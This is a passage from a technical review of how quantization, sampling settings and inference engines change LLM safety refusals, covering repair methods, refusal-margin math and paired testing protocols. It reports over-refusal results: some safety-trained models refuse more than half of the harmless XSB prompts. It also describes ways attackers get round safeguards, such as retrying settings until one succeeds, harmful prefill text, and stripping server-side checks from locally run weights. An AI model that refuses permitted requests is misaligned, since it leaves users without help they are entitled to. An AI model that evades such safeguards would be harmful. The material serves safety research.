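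They also claim, incorrectly, that with α = 1 and the full vocabulary, this loss is lowest when the rounded model exactly matches the fine-tuned one. Suppose fine-tuning lowered a token's probability from 20% to 10%, and let q be its probability in the rounded model. The terms containing q add up to −0.1 log q + 0.2 log q = 0.1 log q, which falls without limit as q approaches zero, so the loss rewards pushing q below the fine-tuned model's 10%. This may explain why the full-vocabulary version broke down at α = 1, with a perplexity of about 69,000. The version limited to 500 tokens stayed stable, and the researchers set α to 0.75.

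They tested it with both weights and activations rounded to 4 bits, which is harder than rounding the weights alone. The table shows accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge.

| Model | Before rounding | Best other method | With the contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6% | 57.5% | 60.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0% | 48.9% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 69.4% | 66.5% | 66.8% |

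The method recovered about half of the loss for Llama 3.1 and a tenth of it for Qwen2. It took 26 minutes for Llama 2 7B, compared with 22 for the method it builds on, and perplexity rose slightly. Wee and colleagues compared values of α on the same benchmark they used for the final results, which may have inflated the Llama 3.1 score. At the other values they tried, that score ranged from 58.1% to 59.0%. SafetyBench measures whether a model can recognize unsafe behaviour, not whether it refuses harmful requests, but they also tested Qwen2 7B on such requests and report that their version resisted them best.

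*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the rounding step in quantization to repair damage from earlier fine-tuning. In an aligned model, harmful and harmless prompts produce clearly different internal activity, and fine-tuning blurs the difference. The researchers train a simple classifier on each layer of the original aligned model to tell the two apart. They then adjust the scaling and clipping used in quantization to move activity on harmful prompts back to the harmful side of the classifier's boundary, while aiming to leave activity on harmless prompts unchanged.

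The calibration needs 150 harmful prompts and 50 harmless ones, but it doesn't need model answers to them. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on data in which 5% of the examples were harmful, and the model then gave harmful answers to 40.4% of test requests. After 8-bit quantization with their method, the rate was 7.9%, and accuracy on a general knowledge test had fallen by 0.7 points. Safety improved more in two other models, which lost 1.5 and 2.3 points of accuracy. The process used 7 GB of processor memory for a 7-billion-parameter model.

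When Tan and colleagues rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits, harmful answers fell to 2.9%. But accuracy also dropped to 28.4% and the text became less coherent, so the lower rate wasn't a real gain in safety. The same happened at 8 bits when they calibrated only on harmful prompts. Their capability tests covered general knowledge, mathematics and the sentiment of film reviews, so the tests wouldn't show whether the model had started refusing harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

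### Leaving some weights unrounded

Another option is to keep the weights that matter most for safety at 16 bits. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, score each weight by how strongly it affects a fairness or safety loss, minus how strongly it affects general performance. They measure each effect by the average squared gradient over 128 examples. The top 60% of weights stay at 16 bits, and AWQ rounds the rest to 4 bits.

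Keeping 60% of the weights at 16 bits and rounding the rest to 4 bits gives up much of the memory saving. The average is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, which is 30% less memory than storing all the weights at 16 bits. Rounding all of them to 4 bits would save 75%. Keeping only the top 20% at 16 bits would bring the average down to 6.4 bits.

The table shows the share of harmful requests in Do-Not-Answer that got harmful answers, and the share of harmful requests in Korean that got safe answers.

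| Model and test | 16 bits | AWQ | AWQ with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, harmful | 5.4% | 8.0% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmful | 6.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harmful | 3.2% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 7B, safe in Korean | 50.9% | 45.3% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safe in Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, safe in Korean | 81.3% | 80.2% | 90.1% |

Protecting weights recovered about half of Gemma's small loss on Do-Not-Answer, as we would expect. The Korean result for Llama is much harder to explain. Leaving weights unrounded should bring a model closer to the original, yet the protected version scored 51 points above the original. The remaining rounding errors may have happened to make the model more cautious, or the test conditions may have differed in some other way.

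In a control experiment, Al Hakim and colleagues reversed the fairness score so that it protected the least relevant 60% of weights. Puzzlingly, this made fairness worse than when AWQ rounded everything. The result supports their choice of weights, but it also suggests that mixing the two precisions has effects of its own. The protected models remained generally useful, winning at least as often as the 16-bit ones in a comparison of everyday answers.

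They also compared their scoring with the older one in *Q-resafe* on Llama 3.1. Theirs gave better fairness results, particularly when only 20% of weights stayed at 16 bits. On Do-Not-Answer, the *Q-resafe* scoring was safer at every setting. At the 20% setting, it led to 3.4% harmful answers, compared with 4.8% for theirs.

### Choosing between the repairs

The four approaches solve different problems, and the developers tested them on different models, so their safety scores can't be ranked against each other.

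| Approach | What it optimizes | Data and models needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective patching (*Q-resafe*) | Preference for the original model's answers | Prompts and the original model | 1.2 processor hours for a 7B model |
| Contrastive loss (Wee and colleagues) | Closeness to the fine-tuned model and distance from the pre-trained one | Ordinary text and both models | About 4 extra minutes, slightly higher perplexity |
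| Weight protection (Al Hakim and colleagues) | Nothing, since it only selects weights to leave unrounded | Small fairness, safety and general datasets | About 11 bits per weight |
| Realignment (Tan and colleagues) | Separation of harmful from harmless prompts inside the model | 200 prompts and the original aligned model | 1.4 processor hours, up to 2.3 points of accuracy |

Selective patching and realignment have the strongest results on harmful requests, but both mainly repaired damage that fine-tuning had probably caused. The contrastive loss has the clearest evidence of countering damage caused by rounding itself, though that evidence comes from a multiple-choice test.

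### Releasing a model in the format used for training

Some developers avoid a separate rounding step by fine-tuning the model in the format they plan to release. This is called quantization-aware training, and the 4-bit reinforcement learning by Gu and colleagues is one version of it.

In 2025, OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models for release with most of their weights stored in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. According to OpenAI's release notes, all evaluations used this format, and the model card includes tests of refusals and jailbreaks. Later that year, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 Thinking for 4-bit integer weights and reported its benchmark results at that precision. Those benchmarks mainly covered reasoning, coding and web search, so they provide little evidence about refusals. Testing in the release format removes one source of uncertainty, but anyone who downloads the weights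 can still convert them to another format.

### What happens under a different procedure?

The main objection to all these methods is that a model trained for one procedure may do worse under another. Ousherovitch and Tewari tested this by training models for different numbers of attempts. The table shows the share of mathematics problems that each model solved at least once.

| Trained for | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
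|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 15.8% | 29.6% | 46.3% | 59.8% |
| 4 attempts | 15.2% | 30.5% | 49.2% | 63.8% |
| 16 attempts | 14.5% | 30.1% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| 64 attempts | 13.5% | 28.5% | 49.4% | 67.6% |

Each model did best at the number of attempts it was trained for. Training for 64 attempts raised accuracy by 7.8 points at 64 attempts but lowered it by 2.3 points when the model had only one. The standard errors are about 2 points, so the 2.3-point drop alone could be due to chance, but single-attempt accuracy fell steadily as models were trained for more attempts.

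The same trade-off appeared in a protein model trained to design sequences that balance the water-repelling properties of a given protein. Training for the best of eight designs lowered the average reward for a single design from 7.26 to 5.67, but raised the reward for the best of 32 from 8.89 to 9.94. In another protein task, best-of-eight training also tripled the reward for a single design, because standard training had converged on a mediocre type of design.

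Matching training exactly to the deployment procedure isn't always best. In the supervised voting experiment, when both models were tested with 64 votes, the one trained for 16 votes was more accurate than the one trained for 64 (26.2% against 24.9%). Training for more draws can make the updates noisier, which may outweigh the benefit of a closer match.

Balashankar and colleagues found that the number of draws mattered less. Their transformations for best-of-two and best-of-four each worked best at its intended number of draws, but both beat the other methods at 2, 4 and 32 draws. All three settings select the best answer, so the results don't show what would happen with single draws or with an attacker who keeps the worst answer.

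For quantization, *Q-resafe* includes a limited test across sampling settings, using a version of its repair that leaves important weights at 16 bits instead of retraining them. Under six combinations of temperature, top-k and top-p, the 4-bit Llama model's rate of harmful answers stayed within 1.3 percentage points of the original's. The repair therefore kept the model about as safe as the original under new sampling settings, but both models still fulfilled between 18% and 31% of requests. The main experiments on all four repairs tested each repair in the format it was fitted to, so they don't show whether it would survive being quantized again into another format.

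The risk is greatest when a scorer has been filtering out a model's bad answers. In the opening example, model B is the right choice for a service that returns the best of four answers. If the company later drops the scorer to save money, 80% of users will get the answer worth 4 points.

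## Can a model be trained to behave the same under many procedures?

Training can make refusals much more stable across sampling settings. In one recent test, trained models almost never switched from refusing to complying. But the protection often weakens under conditions that training didn't cover, and some of the most stable models also refuse many harmless requests.

### Three objectives

Developers often can't tell which inference procedure people will use. Let S_c be a model's score under procedure c, and let w_c be the weight the developer gives that procedure, with the weights adding up to 1. Training could then try to maximise any of the following:

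- the average score, Σ w_c S_c
- the worst score, min S_c
- the average minus a penalty for spread, Σ w_c S_c − λ (max S_c − min S_c)

The number λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the score is the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses, all procedures have equal weight, and λ is 0.5.

| Model | Greedy | Temperature 1 | 4-bit weights | Average | Worst | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
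| A | 98 | 96 | 70 | 88 | 70 | 74 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Model A has the better average, and model B has the better worst case. Model B scores higher on the third objective here, but if λ were 0.25, model A would score higher, by 81 to 80.

Low spread is a poor goal on its own. If B refused only 10% of harmful requests under every procedure, its spread would still be zero. With λ at 3, even the third objective would rank B above A, because B would score 10 and A would score 88 − 3 × 28 = 4. The worst-case objective would still rank A higher. All three objectives also need to count helpful answers to harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything is perfectly stable.

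The average suits a service that knows how much of its traffic runs under each procedure. The worst case makes more sense when users control the settings, because someone who wants a harmful answer can keep trying until one setting works.

### How large a margin does a refusal need?

A model can tolerate changes in temperature and rounding if it strongly prefers refusal to begin with. Suppose an answer can open with either a refusal or compliance, and the model's score for refusal is higher by m. At temperature T the odds of refusal are e^(m/T) to 1. To keep the probability of compliance at or below δ, the margin must satisfy

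m ≥ T ln((1 − δ)/δ).

If rounding can change each score by up to r, the margin could shrink by 2r, so the requirement becomes

m ≥ 2r + T ln((1 − δ)/δ).

To limit the chance of compliance to 1%, the model needs a margin of 4.6 at temperature 1 and 9.2 at temperature 2, before rounding. Rounding errors of up to 0.5 per score add 1 to each figure. With the same rounding errors, greedy decoding needs only a margin above 1. Repeated sampling raises the requirement fairly slowly. Keeping the chance of any compliance in ten samples below 1% takes a margin of about 13.8 at temperature 2, before rounding.

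The margin has to be specific to the safety decision. Doubling all of a model's scores would double every margin, but this is the same as halving the temperature, so it would also make stories and other answers less varied. It would double any rounding errors already in the scores too.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) suggests that refusals can be stable while other text varies. It reports that raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 made answers more diverse with every alignment method it compares, and did not necessarily weaken safety. It also warns that alignment can make models overconfident, which greatly reduces the effect of temperature.

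### Training under varied procedures

Average behaviour across procedures is the easiest objective to train for, because the software can draw a procedure at random for each example. In theory, training with one well-chosen procedure is sometimes enough, as with the memoryless schedule for image generators. But tuning at a single setting can leave a behaviour dependent on the sampler, as happened when Saito and colleagues reduced bias in Dream.

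Direct tests of training language models across a range of temperatures are hard to find. *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024) describes a related method, in which one model learns to write difficult prompts while another learns to answer them safely. The second model's safety varied less with temperature than that of a model trained by supervised fine-tuning, which became less safe when the temperature was too low or too high. Because the method varies the prompts and not the temperature, the result shows only that training on varied prompts may help a model stay safe across temperatures.

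Diffusion language models provide a more direct test. In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream on texts with a random share of the tokens masked, from almost none to all. The models learned to fill every masked position with the end-of-text token if the answer was harmful, and to restore the original words if it was acceptable. The randomly masked texts resemble the partly written answers that a decoder produces at different stages and in different orders.

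The table shows how often LLaDA gave harmful answers to one set of adversarial prompts.

| Decoding order | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 71.3% | 22.5% |
| Right to left | 76.9% | 8.8% |
| Highest confidence first | 76.3% | 12.5% |
| Lowest entropy first | 75.0% | 9.4% |
| Random | 73.1% | 18.1% |

The average fell from 74.5% to 14.3% and the worst rate from 76.9% to 22.5%, but the spread grew from 5.6 to 13.7 points, so a developer who looked only at spread would have kept the original model.

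The training reduced ordinary ability only slightly, with mathematics scores falling by 0.8 to 2.1 points across the three models. But Jeung and colleagues measured those scores only when the models generated their highest-confidence tokens first, so we can't tell whether the models stay equally helpful under other orders. That gap matters because a model that ends its answer immediately counts as safe. Even before the training, Dream had a harmful rate of just 0.6% when generating from right to left, mainly because it wrote almost nothing but end-of-text tokens.

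### Training with noise in the weights

Quantization changes a model's weights slightly, so developers can prepare for it by training the model to behave well when its weights are a little wrong. Sharpness-aware minimization applies the worst-case objective to this problem. *Bi-LoRA* (2025) writes it as

min_W max_{‖ε‖≤ρ} L(W + ε),

where L is the training loss and ε is any change to the weights W no larger than ρ. The usual aim is better performance on new data, so its effect on refusals needs separate tests.

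Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, instead use the average loss over random changes to the weights. After ordinary safety training, they add a small random change v to the weights and measure the loss, then subtract the same change and measure again. They compare the two losses to find which direction along v lowers the loss, and move the weights that way. On average, these steps follow the gradient of the loss averaged over random noise. They concentrate the updates on the layers where noise or quantization harms safety most.

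The paper tests Llama 3 8B on harmful requests from HarmBench. The table shows the rate of unsafe answers, averaged over the paper's three measures.

| Change at inference | Original | After safety training | After noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 6.6% | 6.8% |
| 4-bit weights | 20.7% | 10.3% | 8.8% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 34.7% | 23.8% | 19.1% |
| Noise in the weights | 22.4% | 12.4% | 12.0% |
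| Noise in the activations | 31.5% | 24.5% | 22.3% |

Ordinary safety training produced most of the improvement. The noise training helped most when both weights and activations were at 4 bits, and added about 13% to the training time. Ten steps with noise helped more than ten more steps of ordinary training, so extra training alone doesn't explain the benefit.

It is less clear why noise training works. A version that didn't select layers lowered the unsafe rate with 4-bit weights from 10.3% to 6.9%, although the method had never used quantization. But it made no difference under the weight noise in the table, which is closer than quantization to what the model had trained on. Either the training noise differed too much in size from the noise in the table, or something other than tolerance to noise caused the improvement.

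Training a model with rounding doesn't automatically protect its refusals either. Al Hakim and colleagues conclude from earlier work that quantization-aware training tends to weaken safety, just as other kinds of fine-tuning can, even when the data is harmless.

### Learning to recover from an unsafe beginning

A sampler sometimes picks an unlikely first word, and a model that has learned only to start with a refusal may then continue with a harmful answer. Deeper alignment teaches the model to return to a refusal later in the answer. Suppose 10% of answers start without the refusal. If the model then has a 5% chance of returning to a refusal at each of the next 100 tokens, the chance that it never does is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The rate of answers that stay harmful falls from 10% to about 0.06%.

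In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared aligned models with their unaligned versions and found that the next-token probabilities differed most over the first few tokens. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers started the unaligned version's answers with "I cannot fulfill", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 5.4%. Safety training can therefore appear successful while changing little beyond the opening words.

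To deepen the alignment, the researchers fine-tuned the chat model on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse immediately. The other half, they gave it the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to continue with the refusal. They also trained it on ordinary instructions paired with its own earlier answers, which helped it stay useful.

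Qi, Panda and colleagues then sampled from the model with varied temperature, top-k and top-p. The rate of harmful results fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on one set of requests and from 84.3% to 1.0% on another. The win rate for general answers against those of an older model fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained two models to write a special reset token and start again if an answer becomes unsafe. The server discards everything before the reset. The table compares the two models' rates of unsafe answers to 1,033 prompts with those of models trained on the same data without resets.

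| Model | Greedy | Temperature 1 | At least one unsafe in ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary training | 5.2% | 14.4% | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B, with resets | 1.5% | 2.8% | 16% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ordinary training | 10.8% | 25.2% | Over 80% |
| Gemma 2 2B, with resets | 6.1% | 7.6% | 39% |

This is some of the clearest evidence that training can make safety depend less on the sampler. Moving from greedy decoding to temperature 1 multiplied Llama's unsafe rate by 2.8 with ordinary training and by 1.9 with resets. For Gemma, the figures were 2.3 and 1.2, so the improvement doesn't come only from starting at a lower rate. However, the method relies on the server to remove the discarded text, so it would fail if another company ran the same weights without removing that text.

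### Checking the answer at any depth

Even after training for deeper alignment, a model may not recover from an unsafe passage longer than those in its training. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that models with this training refused only about 40% of the time after 500 tokens of harmful text.

Their alternative leaves the weights unchanged and adds a check to the inference procedure. At regular intervals, the server copies the unfinished answer and adds to the copy the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. In one version, the model writes up to 20 more tokens, and the server stops the original answer if those tokens contain a refusal. In the other, a simple classifier trained on harmful and harmless conversations reads the model's internal activity at the marker.

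The classifier version stopped nearly 100% of harmful answers at every depth up to 2,500 tokens. With Gemma 2 9B, it wrongly flagged 0.4% of the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in XSTest and at most 1.8% of the questions in seven ordinary benchmarks. Each check took about 25 milliseconds.

The check also survived further fine-tuning better than trained recovery did. Gemma's trained recovery at a depth of 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10% after 50 steps of training on harmless instructions, while the classifier still stopped over 99% of harmful answers after 1,000 steps. But Zhang, Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who runs the model on their own computer can remove the check, and that users may see some harmful text before it takes effect.

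### Deciding before answering

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, accept that a few early tokens determine the rest of the answer, and train the model to make an explicit decision in those tokens. The model assesses what the user wants, then writes a label such as "comply" or "refuse" before replying. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards the correct label on conversations known to be harmful or harmless. Another version uses a judge model and allows a third label, for redirecting the user safely.

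The researchers tested whether sampling could change the decision. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B models 104 direct harmful requests and drew 12 samples for each request across a grid of temperatures, top-p values and top-k values. They then compared the 1,248 samples from each model with the label chosen under greedy decoding. The trained models switched to compliance at most 0.2% of the time. When the untrained Llama switched to "comply", about two-thirds of its answers were harmful.

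Some of the three-label Qwen models changed label in 20% to 30% of samples, but always between refusing and redirecting, so their safety was unchanged.

The test leaves some room for doubt because all the models were already fairly safe on these requests. Even without training, at most 9% of requests led to a harmful answer in any of the 12 samples. The 1,248 samples also come from only 104 requests. Even if a model never complied with any of them, as many as 2.8% of similar requests could still get it to comply, at the 95% confidence level. More difficult requests would better test how much the training helped.

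A stable decision also doesn't guarantee recovery later in the answer. When Ma and colleagues placed harmful text after a refusal label, the trained Llama kept much of its protection when the passage was short. Qwen gained little from training, and protection eventually declined in every model.

### The cost in refusals and computing time

Excessive refusal is the most serious objection to this kind of training. The next table gives results for the version of Ma and colleagues' method that rewards correct labels. The safety score is the average share of safe answers across five sets of adversarial conversations, and XSTest and XSB measure refusals of harmless prompts.

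| Model | Safe answers | Refusals on XSTest | Refusals on XSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

The paper describes the loss of helpfulness as modest, but both trained models refuse more than half of the harmless prompts in XSB. For Qwen, much of the increase in refusals came from the instruction to assess and decide, which raised its refusal rate on XSB to 37.9% before any training.

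Other methods had smaller side effects. A2D caused no false refusals on XSTest. With A2D, LLaDA answered 47.1% of 70 long harmless prompts, down from 55.7%, but that is six fewer prompts, and LLaDA-1.5 answered six more. Gemma falsely refused slightly fewer XSTest prompts with trained recovery (12.8%) than without it (14.0%), while Llama 2 falsely refused more.

The computing time needed for training depends on the objective. Four temperatures, three truncation rules and three number formats make 36 procedures. Drawing one at random for each example adds little computation, although the updates become noisier and switching number formats may be awkward. Finding the worst of the 36 requires testing all of them or using an approximation. Some methods also need more computing time after training. On safety prompts, the reset method made users wait about a second longer for the first useful word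 and reduced useful output per second by about 12%.

Even a large set of training procedures can't cover every later change. A new number format may change the scores in a way that didn't occur in training, and a company may fine-tune the model again. The margin formula still applies at higher temperatures because it describes the effect of temperature, but it can't predict the size of a rounding error that nobody has measured.

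### When the output should change

Many users change a setting because they want different output. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) describes greedy decoding as stable but prone to repetition, and sampling as more varied but riskier for quality. Someone who raises the temperature to get ten ideas for a story would gain nothing if the model gave the same idea every time. Best-of-N also needs variety, since choosing among identical answers can't improve the result.

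Developers can avoid this conflict by applying invariance only to particular behaviours, as Howard and colleagues do for refusals with refusal-gated decoding.

Even refusals shouldn't always be stable. If a model wrongly refuses a harmless medical question under greedy decoding, a user who tries again at a higher temperature may get a useful answer. Training the model to repeat its greedy decision would remove that chance, so developers need to correct the decision before they make it stable.

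## How should a change of inference procedure be tested before deployment?

A developer should run the same safety prompts under the old procedure and the exact procedure that will replace it, then count separately how many answers became unsafe and how many became safe, because the average can stay the same even when many answers change. Even if 300 answers are all safe, the true failure rate could still be nearly 1%. The results are useful only if the developer also records everything that could have affected the output.

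### What to record

The same weights can behave differently on two inference engines, the programs that run a model. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on six engines with greedy decoding, 16-bit weights and one request at a time. On school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.5% on the reference engine and 61.9% on another, Ollama.

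Hidden defaults explain much of this gap. Ollama penalizes tokens that have already appeared and adds an extra start-of-text token to the prompt. In separate tests, turning off the penalty raised the score by 11.7 points and removing the token raised it by 7.4. A record that listed only "temperature zero" would omit both settings.

The success rate of adversarial prompts also differed between engines, by 8.9 percentage points for one model, though Llama 3.1 8B resisted them consistently. If the researchers used the benchmark's standard 100 harmful requests, that difference is about nine requests.

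To make a safety test repeatable, a developer would need to record at least the following.

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Weights | Exact file or checkpoint, including any adapters |
| Precision | Format of the weights, activations and key-value cache, plus the quantization method, group size and calibration data |
| Engine | Name, version, optimization settings, processor type and batch size |
| Sampler | Temperature, top-p, top-k, penalties and seeds, including values left at their defaults |
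| Step count | For diffusion models, the number of steps, output length, and decoding order or solver |
| Acceleration | Draft model and acceptance rule |
| Input | System prompt, chat template and filters |
| Judge | Model, version, instructions and sampling settings |

Users of a hosted model can't see most of these details. Pape and colleagues advise them to record the provider, the exact model name, the date and every parameter they sent, and to repeat important tests because the provider may change something without notice. Some services route each request to one of several providers, so users of those services should also record which provider answered.

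Researchers often don't report which inference engine they used. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 conference papers whose authors had run open models themselves. Of the 2,257 that came without code, only 36% named the engine.

Official guidance is recent. In early 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends recording the sampling settings, provider, model version and any known quantization. It mainly covers capability tests and excludes refusal tests, but these details matter for both.

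### What developers disclose

Developers publish their test results in system cards or model cards, which sometimes reveal differences between the tested system and the one people use. xAI tested a near-final version of Grok 4 Fast, according to its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). The public API also adds a fixed safety prompt and input filters, so readers need to know whether each test included them.

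According to Anthropic's July 2026 system card, Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API with no system prompt. A system prompt is part of the input, not the inference procedure, but test results from the website still can't be assumed to apply to the API.

Stating the settings also lets a developer correct them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives effort levels, which control how much a model reasons before answering. Two days after publication, the company corrected the card to say that Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark at "high" effort rather than "max".

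Some developers reduce the number of settings that need testing by restricting what users can change. AllThings.How reports that the API for Claude Opus 4.7 rejects any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. The provider can still change the precision, engine or batch size.

### Comparing models at their default settings

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 open models on the vLLM engine, using each model's recommended sampling settings or the engine's defaults. The temperature was 0.6 for one version of Qwen3-Next, 0.7 for another and 1.1 for Seed-OSS-36B. The researchers did not vary the settings for any individual model.

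Testing each model at its developer's suggested settings can show which gives fewer unsafe answers under those settings, but not how much of the difference comes from the weights rather than the sampler. The comparison is still useful because many people keep the defaults. Seed-OSS, for example, belonged to one of the three most vulnerable model families, but it also ran at a much higher temperature than either version of Qwen3-Next. Also testing every model at two or three shared temperatures would help separate the effect of the weights from that of the sampler.

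Li and colleagues had the judge model classify each response nine times and took the majority label, which reduced random judging errors. If a judge mislabels a response 10% of the time at random, the majority label is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. But repeated judging doesn't correct a consistent bias in the judge or show whether the tested model would answer differently on a second attempt.

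### Counting changes in each direction

In a paired test, every prompt goes through both procedures. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts and gets these results:

| | Safe under the new procedure | Unsafe under the new procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Safe under the old procedure | 870 | 30 |
| Unsafe under the old procedure | 30 | 70 |

Both procedures give 900 safe answers, so the average is the same, but 30 answers changed from safe to unsafe and 30 from unsafe to safe. The developer should read the 30 newly unsafe answers to judge how dangerous they are.

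The usual statistical test for paired labels, McNemar's test, uses only the prompts whose label changed and tests whether changes in each direction are equally likely. A split of 30 to 30 gives no sign of an overall shift. If 45 had become unsafe and 15 safe, the unsafe rate would have risen by three percentage points, and chance would produce such an uneven split less than once in 1,000 tests.

The developer should also run the old procedure twice, since Larsen found that labels can change between identical runs. If 50 labels change between those two runs, most of the 60 changes are probably ordinary variation.

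*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) used paired tests to study how batching affects refusals at temperature zero. Across 15 models, 159 answers changed from compliance to refusal and 81 changed from refusal to compliance. Because the net change was towards refusal, comparing only the total number of refusals would have hidden the 81 that were lost.

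Another of Kadadekar's experiments varied which other requests were in the batch. He found no significant average effect, although the experiment could reliably detect only changes of at least 4.7 points. Of the 31 answers that became safer or less safe, 28 became less safe. This pattern is worrying, but it is based on few answers, and he could confirm in only 22.1% of cases that requests had shared a batch.

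Someone should read the changed answers before drawing conclusions. In his first experiment, with three small models, Kadadekar reviewed 63 apparent changes and found that only 17 were real. Many of the others were refusals in different words. His review reduced the estimated rate of safety changes from 0.51% to about 0.16%, although he was the only reviewer.

Ordinary questions provide a useful control. In the same experiment, safety labels changed more often than labels on capability questions under automated scoring (0.51% against 0.14%), which suggested that batching particularly affected safety. But across the 15 models, the two rates were nearly equal. These questions can't replace the safety prompts, because Kadadekar found that quality scores were a poor guide to safety in quantized models.

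Some published figures count changes in only one direction. Howard and colleagues measured how often a harmless greedy answer became harmful at temperature 2. Their figure leaves out harmful greedy answers that became harmless, so it can't show whether the overall rate of harmful answers rose.

### How many prompts are enough?

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible:

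p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With 300 clean answers and no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. A model that fails 1% of the time would pass this test 4.9% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean answers. These limits apply only to prompts like the ones in the test, so clean answers to 3,000 simple requests are little evidence of how the model handles adversarial ones.

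Detecting a change in the average depends on how many labels flip. Let D be the share of prompts whose label changes and d the net change in the unsafe rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% level, a paired test needs roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × D/d².

If both procedures use the same prompts and 6% of labels change, detecting a net change of three percentage points takes about 520 prompts, and detecting a net change of one point takes about 4,700. With separate prompts for each procedure and a refusal rate near 90%, detecting a one-point change would take about 14,000 prompts per procedure. Showing that the procedures are equivalent still requires an equivalence test.

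### Why repeated answers don't replace more prompts

A test of 300 answers could use 300 prompts once each or 30 prompts ten times each. Suppose 5% of all possible prompts always produce an unsafe answer and the rest never do. A random set of 30 prompts would miss all the unsafe ones 21% of the time, and repeating each prompt ten times would not change that. If such a test found no unsafe answers, the upper limit on the unsafe rate would be about 10%, because the 300 answers would amount to only 30 independent trials.

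More generally, for m prompts with k answers each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

B/m + W/(mk),

where B measures how much the failure rate varies between prompts and W measures how much answers to the same prompt vary. Extra answers reduce only the second term. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduces a report on statistical models for benchmark results. NIST researchers applied these models to 22 language models on three benchmarks, and the method can separate different sources of variation and estimate how difficult each question is.

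Sampling several answers to the same prompt is still useful for measuring how often the model fails on it, especially when an attacker could try the prompt many times. A developer with a limited budget could sample one or two answers to every prompt, then draw more for prompts whose answers changed or that seem especially dangerous.

### A workable order

The first test should use the exact configuration planned for deployment, including its system prompt, number format, inference engine and normal batch size. Settings that are safe separately may be unsafe together, so testing each one separately can't replace this test.

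The next step is to start from the deployed configuration and vary one setting at a time. With seven settings that each have three possible values, this takes 15 tests, whereas testing every combination would take 2,187. If the deployed configuration has failed, these tests help find the cause. If it has passed, they show which future changes would need the most care.

Kadadekar recommends testing quantization before batching because quantization had much larger effects in his related experiments. Relaxed speculative decoding and low step counts in diffusion models are also worth testing early, since both can change the output distribution substantially.

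Kadadekar's follow-up shows how to isolate a cause. On a newer server, he reran 55 prompts whose scores had changed under batching. With ordinary settings, 22 labels changed, but none did after he switched on routines that stop batch size from affecting rounding. This is strong evidence that rounding caused those changes, at least for these three small models on one engine and processor type.

Running many comparisons also produces false alarms. If none of 14 changes has any effect and each is tested independently with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 51%. The developer should therefore confirm surprising results on new prompts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly advises evaluators to choose settings using one set of questions and report results from another.

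### Which combinations need testing?

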